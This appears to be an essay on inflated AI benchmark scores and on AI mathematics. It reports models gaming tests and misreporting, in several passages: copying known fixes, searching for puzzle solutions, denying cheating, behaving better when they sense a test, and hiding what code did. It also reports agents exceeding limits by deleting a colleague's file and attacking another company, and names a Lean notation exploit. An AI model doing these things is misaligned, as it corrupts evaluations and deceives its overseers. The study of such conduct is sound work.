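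*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor used an AI auditor to read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Usually it found the merged change or the corrected file on the web, and sometimes it searched the project's history. Cursor then deleted the history, blocked internet access except for software downloads, and ran the test again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

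Opus copied far more often than the drop in its score suggests. About 55 of its 87 points came from tasks where it retrieved the repair, but it lost only 14 points when Cursor closed off the sources. Opus could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did, after finding that some models copied repairs from project histories. By September 2026, several developers were quoting DeepSWE instead. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, lists DeepSWE launch scores of 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Developers tested their own models under conditions they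 chose and took many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or announcements, so the scores are not a controlled comparison. Marie notes that researchers once raised a single model's score by 10.7 points by changing only the software around it, which is more than the eight points between the highest and lowest of these four scores.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a general rule for such cases, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a score should also publish how reviewers checked the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should report its score separately.

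The separate score could distinguish between models with the same overall score. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 80%. The first solves 395 of the 418 tasks with no known flaws and 5 of the 82 flawed ones, while the second solves 369 and 31. On the tasks with no known flaws, the first scores 94% and the second 88%. The second model's 31 passes on flawed tasks suggest that it has seen the answers.

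Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this for real models, because OpenAI published the results of its 2026 audits without identifying the tasks that failed. In 2024, by contrast, it released its developers' ratings for every task they screened. Ganhotra also notes that model developers already know about memorization. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, both companies mentioned it in notes to their SWE-bench scores but still reported the scores.

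Ganhotra wants the same rule for private benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without revealing the test's contents. It would help if the company described how it built and checked the test, but readers would still have to take the score on trust.

The proposed public list of unstated requirements would show developers exactly what to train for. Adding those requirements to the task descriptions, or dropping the tasks, would be better. Records of individual runs seem more valuable, because they exposed the copying by both IQuest-Coder-V1 and Opus 4.8. SPEC's rules similarly let rivals demand the raw files behind a processor score.

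### How much of the rise was real

Between August 2024 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 48 points, from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 80.9%. Most of the increase was probably progress. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for about 6 points, and reading the project history gave IQuest-Coder-V1 about 5. Memory may also have raised scores on sound tasks. Nobody has measured by how much, but the effect would have to be very large to account for the other 40 points or so.

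METR's maintainers judged the repairs directly, so their verdicts are better evidence. On the same 95 tasks, the number of repairs that passed the tests rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, and the number the maintainers would have merged also rose. METR estimates that the adjusted merge rate grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but calls this weak evidence. When METR counts only the best models of their time, the difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a very large margin of error.

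The maintainers also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote noticeably better code than Claude Opus 4, although it passed the tests on only three more tasks. A benchmark that gives credit only for passing tests can understate improvements in code quality, just as it overstates progress that comes from memory.

For the most recent models, a larger share of the rise is false. Jain gives scores with and without access to the answers on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers other programming languages:

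| Model, at maximum effort | Ordinary setup | History and internet restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

The score rose by 14.8 points over two generations in the ordinary setup but by only 6.0 with the restrictions, so about 40% of the gain remained. The share that reflects real progress could be higher or lower, because the restrictions also prevent a model from reading documentation, which a human programmer would do, and don't stop it from reproducing memorized repairs. OpenAI's models generally lost less than Anthropic's, so the loophole also distorted the ranking. Composer 2.5 was level with GPT-5.4 in the ordinary setup and almost 4 points behind it under the restrictions.

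A model's score on SWE-bench Verified may not predict how useful it is in practice. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark on their own, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Anyone relying on the score would have expected them to work faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the METR result is a poor guide to current tools.

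## AI agents that cheat while being tested

In most of the cases so far, people found the way to raise the score. An agent can also find one by itself during a test, even if its developer neither intended it nor knows about it. Claude Opus 4.8 did this when it retrieved known repairs on SWE-bench Pro. A developer who reports a score inflated this way may be acting in good faith.

Evaluators can say that a model cheated without settling what its motives were. Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 they wrote that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how the task works, "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". Some models get hold of the answer, and others satisfy the scorer without doing the task. Agents have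 more opportunities for both than chatbots do, because they can run programs and often use the internet.

Training probably explains part of this behavior. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior gets a high reward. If a shortcut gets as much reward as honest work, training can reinforce the shortcut.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) gave an early warning that models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores on METR's tasks without solving them. The models seemed to understand the tasks, since they disavowed cheating when METR asked about it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's rates of cheating as 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering tasks. Cheating can also do damage beyond the score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat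 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 attacked another company, Hugging Face.

### Passes and solves

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how much cheating inflates scores on Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from past hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the solver has to break into a deliberately weak program or study files to find a hidden string of text. The scorer checks only the string, and competitors have published solutions to many of the puzzles.

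The researchers gave 22 models the same 23 puzzles of medium difficulty, along with a web search tool and up to 30 minutes per puzzle. Each model went through the puzzles three times, with different instructions about cheating each time, which produced 1,518 records. An AI model read each record, a program searched for signs of cheating that the AI model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The analysis left out the 23 records from one of Grok 4.20's three rounds because the model had hardly attempted the puzzles.

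A run counts as a pass if the model submits the right string, and as a solve if the record also shows no sign of cheating. In the first round, when the instructions didn't mention cheating, 210 of 506 runs passed, a pass rate of 41.5%. The record showed cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%), which left 132 solves, a solve rate of 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated or tried to.

The 15.4-point gap between the two rates is the part of the score that came from runs with cheating. It is a first estimate of the test-specific gain, which an ordinary leaderboard would report as ability. The share of passes that involved cheating varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two, while GPT-5.5 passed 19 and solved 15.

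However, the estimate is probably too high, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out on its own. The researchers also counted any search for a puzzle's published solution as cheating, even if the search found nothing, so some of the 78 passes may have been the model's own work. The other two rounds help to show how large the overestimate is.

### What instructions changed

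In the second round, the models received a standard instruction to solve each puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. In the third, they received a stricter one that listed the prohibited actions and warned that evaluators were monitoring the test and that any cheating meant automatic failure.

| Instruction | Pass rate | Solve rate | Cheated passes | Runs with any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
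| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 78 | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 30 | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 11 | 8.5% |

The last column shows what Kouremetis and colleagues call cheat propensity, which includes failed attempts. The instructions cut it by about three-quarters without reducing the number of honest solutions. But eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the severe instruction, and in seven runs a model mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and then broke it. The number of runs in which a model looked for answers online fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which it searched the test environment for them rose from 15 to 20.

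A few models cheated more when the researchers told them not to. Kouremetis (2026) counts four such models in a blog summary, also titled *Every Model Cheats*, and attributes the increases to the instructions. The paper itself attributes them to chance. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which cheated on seven puzzles with no instruction, 16 with the standard instruction and none with the severe one.

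The paper's reading is safer, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per round. The researchers estimate that a model's number of passes can differ by about four between identical rounds, so among 22 models a few will get worse by chance. Still, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later found that a newer model in the same family, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also cheated more when reminded to submit its own work. Repeated runs would show whether some models really do respond this way.

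The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got similar results from tests with clear rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not disclose it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at about 14%. In Dreadnode's three rounds, the same model cheated in 57%, 30% and 9% of runs. The last two rounds included instructions not to cheat, and the British figure falls between their rates.

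### How to correct a score

An evaluator who finds cheating in the records still has to decide what to do with those runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding them when they are rare and scoring them as failures when they are common. The choice can matter more than the cheating did, as Dreadnode's figures for all models and for Claude Opus 4.8 show:

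| Treatment of runs with cheating | All models | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 41.5% | 83% |
| Discard them | 38.9% | 100% |
| Score them as failures | 26.1% | 35% |
| Repeat the test with the standard instruction and score any cheating as failure | 36.0% | 87% |

Opus 4.8 cheated on 15 of the 23 puzzles in the first round and solved the other eight, so discarding the 15 would give it a perfect score. Discarding cheated puzzles inflates scores because models cheat most on puzzles they can't solve. In the first round, there were five puzzles that no model solved honestly, and those five account for 40 of the 78 cheated passes.

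Scoring the runs as failures understates Opus 4.8's ability. It gets credit for eight puzzles that way, but it solved 20 when told not to cheat. In the first round, it ranked joint second by passes and eighth by solves. In the second round, it ranked first by solves.

Repeating the test is the best of the four methods because it shows what a model can do when it is mostly working honestly. It also gives a better estimate of the false gain, about 6 or 7 points rather than 15. Without Grok 4.20, the models passed 42.4% of their runs in the first round and solved 36.0% in the second. All 22 models together passed 41.5% in the first round and solved 34.4% in the third. At least 4 points of the false gain are hard to dispute, because they come from 20 cheated passes on three puzzles for which the later rounds produced only one honest solution.

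As with matrix300, how much of the gain is false depends on the reader's purpose. A government that wants to know whether a model could break into a new system with no published solution should ignore passes the model got by copying.

Disconnecting an agent from the internet is a stronger remedy than instructing it not to cheat. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and allows only approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. But evaluators cannot disconnect agents for BrowseComp, which tests how well they find obscure facts on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was taking this benchmark and obtained the answers, and Anthropic corrected the score. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) cites Anthropic's investigation among several similar episodes. When a benchmark requires web searches, evaluators have to read the records and judge which searches were legitimate.

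### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits of Cybench had made cheating look rare. CAISI searched its old test records in 2025 and reported successful cheating in 0.3% of them. Meerkat, an April 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 passes, or 3.4%. These percentages have different denominators, so each needs its own comparison with Dreadnode's first round:

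| Study | Rate it reported | Dreadnode's rate on the same basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.3% of all runs | 15.4% |
| Meerkat | 3.4% of passes | 37.1% |

Dreadnode's rate is still about 50 times CAISI's and 11 times Meerkat's, partly because their definitions of cheating differ. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Meerkat counted a search only if the model had downloaded a published solution, whereas Dreadnode counted the search itself. CAISI counted only cheating that led to a pass, and called its figure a lower bound. It found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model it checked had tried to guess a hidden string at least once, but none succeeded. Dreadnode's definition was narrower in this respect, because it did not count guessing as cheating.

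The agents and their tools also differed. CAISI tested mostly older models, and all four of its confirmed cases came from two of the more recent ones, GPT-5 and o3. CAISI's agents had to reach the internet through general programming tools, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. A newer model with a search tool is more likely to look for a published solution and to find it, which probably explains much of the gap between CAISI's results and Dreadnode's.

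Another explanation, from Kouremetis and colleagues, is that warnings in earlier tests may have suppressed cheating. Warnings can't explain CAISI's figure, because CAISI later realized that its Cybench instructions had never forbidden models to look up solutions.

The audit methods also missed different things. CAISI's AI reviewers knew the intended solutions, and people checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. That check reduces false alarms but doesn't find cheating the AI reviewers missed. Dreadnode's AI reader overlooked cheating in records of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program to search for it. Only running both audits on the same records would show how much the method affects the results.

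Cheating rates measured with the same method can differ widely between tests. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in no more than about 0.3% of CAISI's runs on SWE-bench Verified, but in 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Several models had found the same loopholes in a few of the CVE-Bench tasks.

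Which developer's models cheat most can also change from one test to another. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated, and a DeepSeek model had the highest rate, 13.9%. In Dreadnode's first round, Anthropic's models cheated most, in 44% of runs, and DeepSeek's least, in 17%. The two studies used different models. Thaman's agents also had no internet access, while Anthropic's models in Dreadnode's test usually cheated by looking up answers online.

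### Do the newest models cheat less?

According to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

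Faisal reports that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

*CheatBench*, which the Center for AI Safety published in September, is a partial test of whether AI agents cheat. Phan and colleagues gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing and board games. In most assignments, they planted a clue to help that an honest worker would not use, such as another candidate's submission. They counted an agent as cheating if it sought that help, whether or not its result improved.

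| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Seven OpenAI and Anthropic models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. Their exact order is uncertain, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but luck cannot explain a difference between 4% and 50%. Rates also fell from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in both tests, from 14.1% to 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios and from 49% to 11% in the nine CheatBench categories with comparable figures for both models.

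This decline is recent. Phan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and found that they cheated less than their successors, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models noticed fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they noticed, so greater ability explains only part of the earlier rise in cheating.

Neither test shows how often a model cheats in general. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every CheatBench run that involved tedious calculation and in none that involved repairing software. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of runs with Meta's own agent software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes its results harder to check. It sells private evaluations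 to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

A cheating rate is a benchmark score, and a model can lower its rate by behaving better only when it detects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports signs of this in a small experiment. In one environment that tempted agents to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

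peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than its predecessor without the added line, so some of the improvement may be real. But if the model often recognizes tests without being told, its rate in ordinary work could be well above 4.1%.

The same experimenter ran the model on a benchmark still in development at Goodhart Labs, where Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first the automatic grader's cheating flags looked like mistakes, because Fable 5.2's explanations seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which hid what its solution did.

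## Unsolved mathematical problems as a test of AI

A model can't copy the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so open problems in mathematics avoid the flaw that inflated scores on SWE-bench Pro and Cybench. Computers can also check many of the solutions. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, is detailed enough for a small program to check every step. The mathematician Stanislav Smirnov, a Fields Medalist, finds it understandable that AI companies test models this way. In an interview for 中国新闻周刊's *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), he said that models had become so strong that suitable tests were hard to find.

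The best-known source of test problems is a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. It lists questions posed by Paul Erdős, who left thousands of them in more than 1,000 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, laboratories realized that the list could serve as a benchmark. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Another website, Left to Solve, has a public leaderboard for people whose AI agents work on its 57,410 open problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems with programs built to check solutions.

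A problem listed as open may already have been solved. On Christmas Day 2025 two enthusiasts announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős Problem 333, which they believed was the first Erdős problem an AI model had solved on its own. A few hours later someone pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. The following January a team led by DeepMind went through 700 problems listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Finding an old solution is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can do new mathematics.

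### How AlphaEvolve exploited its scorers

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs that search for mathematical objects with extreme properties, such as the densest packing of a shape. A language model alters the better programs, a scorer runs the new versions and gives each a number, and the highest-scoring ones become the basis for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it for several.

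They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scorer. One source of loopholes was that the scorer tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is positive from 0 to 1, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points and passes, although it is negative over half the interval. If breaking the condition improves the score, the search will tend to find functions like this one. If the scorer tests more points, a function that oscillates faster can still pass.

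A reliable repair also takes account of how steep the function can be. If its slope is never larger than L and the test points are a distance h apart, then between two points the function can drop at most

L × h / 2

below the lower of the two values. A scorer that accepts only functions above this margin at every test point will never accept one that goes negative. For cos(20πx) the slope reaches about 63, so the margin is about 3.1 and the function fails. A function with a slope of at most 2, tested every 0.01, only has to stay above 0.01. The stricter scorer wrongly rejects some valid functions that come very close to zero, but a mathematician can trust what it accepts.

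People can also catch a false score by studying the object after the search ends. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite number systems. They asked another DeepMind system to derive a formula for the size of each promising set and compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases. They obtained a complete Lean proof for one construction and checked the four-dimensional proof by hand because it was too hard to convert to Lean. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also leaves this follow-up study to the mathematician, along with the design of scorers that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

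### DeepMind's cheating mathematics agents

Automatic proof checkers also have loopholes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro shared 71 problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The instructions forbade cheating. The agents could message each other and read every successful submission in a shared library.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. The final score was 100%, although only 37 of the 71 solutions (52%) were genuine.

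In a proof language such as Lean, an author can give a symbol a new meaning inside a file. If an agent redefines the "less than" sign as a relation that always holds, for example, it can prove any inequality in one line, and the statement still looks the same. One agent called this trick "local notation hacks". A grader can prevent it by fixing the meaning of the problem before reading anything the agent wrote, and then accepting only a proof of that exact statement.

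Nine agents used the exploit readily and five after some hesitation. Another 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed it. Some of the five that hesitated had seen false proofs pass and concluded that the threat of disqualification was a bluff. They were also losing the competition, because a problem left the shared pool as soon as anyone got credit for it. The false proofs therefore stopped honest work on those problems, which is the kind of damage Campbell predicted. One honest agent wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organizers restored integrity. Several agents used a tool they had for reporting bugs, but nobody was actively monitoring the reports.

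### How many problems fell in 2026

Misleading benchmark scores explain little of the recent progress on famous problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous problem of all.

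djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim, so a system can sometimes find one by trying enough candidates, as AlphaEvolve does. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

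Counterexamples make up a similar share of the results in OpenAI's release of October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 problems. For 78 of the problems, or 21%, the result was a counterexample. The papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

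These counts differ in how easily a company could influence them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published papers on 372, a rate of 9%, or about 6% if only full solutions count. The company had earlier announced a rate of 45%, presumably on easier problems. Both rates depend on the mix of easy and hard problems, which OpenAI chose. djbinder's list depends on what mathematicians had written about before the results came in, so it is better evidence of how much AI has achieved.

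### The Fields medalists' declaration

Many mathematicians object to counting these proofs, even if every one is correct. On September 8 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The model proved that solutions to the equations for the motion of fluids can develop a singularity, a point where they break down. Three days later 25 Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), which more than 7,200 people had signed by September 16. The International Mathematical Union had endorsed an earlier statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026).

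The medalists write that AI companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark" harms mathematics. The core of their argument is about a proxy, and one can set it out as follows:

1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding, and solving problems is a means to it.
2. The solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new understanding, because nobody could solve one without new insights.
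3. AI can now supply solutions without the process that produced the understanding.
4. Therefore, the number of solved problems no longer tracks understanding.

As with the British money supply in Goodhart's case, a reliable relation broke down when conditions changed.

### Do all mathematicians want understanding most?

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers disputes the signatories' account of the goal. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want understanding and value problems as a way to get it, to those who want to solve problems and value understanding as a way to do that. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

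This weakens the declaration's claim to speak for mathematics as a whole, but most of the argument still holds. A count of solved problems may satisfy someone who cares mainly about answers, but everyone else still has reason to ask what it measures. Gowers also agrees that the field faces a crisis and that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about age 11, he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered a pattern in the successive differences of powers, which made a later lesson on polynomials much easier to understand. Even before AI, a count of solved problems would not have included this benefit.

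### Did solving a famous problem require understanding it?

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) explains why the old proxy worked. It distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine could check step by step, from an intelligible one, which shows people why a statement is true. The two usually came together because no human could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas.

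Proof and understanding have not always come together. In his response in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points to computer-assisted proofs and to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. William Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces that other mathematicians valued, but critics complained that the proofs were incomplete. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that his own best theorem was a remark at the bottom of a conference slide, which he never wrote up.

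A change in a problem's status from open to solved was probably a good proxy for mathematical progress on famous problems, but a weaker one for a long list like the one on Bloom's site. There, 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those changes only recorded an old proof that somebody had found or verified.

### Do AI solutions come without understanding?

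The claim that AI supplies solutions without understanding could mean that the proofs contain no new ideas, or that people don't yet understand them. The first reading is false in several important cases. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Gowers said he would have recommended such a paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". People improved the result within weeks, and four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. The model's result was a counterexample, so even the share of counterexamples in a set of results is a poor guide to how much people can learn from them.

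Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in two of OpenAI's October solutions. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how changing systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says the two problems could hardly be further apart. Both solutions depended on published ideas, and the medalists complain in the declaration that rushed releases leave no time to cite such work properly.

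The evidence is mixed for the most impressive result in the October release, a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where the real part, a kind of horizontal coordinate, runs from 0 to 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edges. The model proved that no zeros in the strip have a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on the paper's originality, because it presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together, but they also report that other papers have already built on it.

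The statement in the Lean version of that proof is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for the kind of trick DeepMind's agents used. When the statement is short and readable, people can be sure what the model has proved even if they can't follow the proof.

People usually don't understand an AI proof when it appears. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages, with 17 million lines of Lean. Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read, in which AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote the text. However, many human proofs were also not understood when they appeared, though to a lesser degree, and the process the medalists describe, with talks and simplifications that end in a textbook,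 always started after somebody had a solution.

The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about when understanding arrives. A solution used to guarantee that at least one person understood something new. Now the number of solved problems can rise by hundreds in a day, and understanding comes later, if someone does the work. For the unit-distance result, OpenAI published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the proof and presented a simpler version. But for all but ten of the October papers, it released neither the prompts nor a summary of the model's attempts, according to Leech and colleagues.

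### Two purposes for one count

The count of solved problems is also a proxy for different things to different people. For an AI company, solving a famous open problem is excellent evidence that its model can do research mathematics, because hundreds of people tried and failed, and a checker can confirm the proof. Mathematicians took a solution as evidence that their field understood more. AI has weakened only this second inference. That can happen without anyone cheating, and a better checker would not fix it.

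*This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) describes OpenAI's October papers as "exhaust fumes" from internal benchmarking. On this view, the company had already learned what it wanted from the test, and the papers were by-products left to the mathematical community.

### Harm to the supply of problems

The medalists say that the proxy has failed, and they also warn that mass production of answers could "destroy fertile ground". In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Terence Tao, one of the 25, argued that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He also argued that even a rumor of progress can set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original project has run its course. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas secret.

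The Navier–Stokes result is the main example. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published important progress on related questions. According to 中国新闻周刊, Buckmaster accused the company of increasing its effort after hearing about their work. He also suspected that its model had seen unpublished drafts he had used in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied this but conceded that it could not completely rule out that user data had played an indirect role in training.

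Smirnov compares AI to an excavator at an archaeological dig, which works faster than people with hand tools but may destroy what they would have preserved. The comparison seems too strong in one respect, because a solved problem, unlike a broken vase, remains available to anyone who wants to find a better proof. The loss is mainly of motivation, and there is some evidence for it. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because there is no point now that AI can solve them.

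Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time, had the opposite experience. He studies ideas from AI models, simplifies and generalizes them, and says his final proofs are easier to read than the model's. Other people now contact him to collaborate. Both cases are anecdotes, and they may describe different kinds of people. But if the field depends on experts like Alon to choose and develop the problems, newcomers' enthusiasm may not make up for losing those experts.

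### The case for taking the answers

One objection to the declaration is that a true answer can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians often prove theorems by assuming an unproved conjecture, and all those theorems become unconditional once someone proves the conjecture. Leech and colleagues expect this from the zeta result, which also covers a wider family of functions. Timothy Nguyen adds that mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, so machine-checked theorems give them more results to work with.

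Some answers lose their value quickly. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made the 7/8 result for the zeta function redundant after six weeks, though the method behind that result may still help elsewhere.

People can also study the proofs afterwards. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever ideas in all 372 solutions would find new uses for them, some practical. He rejects a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. He compares the complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his identities. Aaronson takes his own argument as a reason to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, so his view is closer to the medalists' than this comparison suggests.

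Timothy Nguyen, writing for himself and not for DeepMind, thinks the objections "will not age well". He compares the medalists' position to regret over navigation skills that satellites made obsolete. He argues that if some celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. The navigation analogy suits people who only want a position on a map, but it fits mathematics less well because many people in the field value knowing why an answer is right. Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding.

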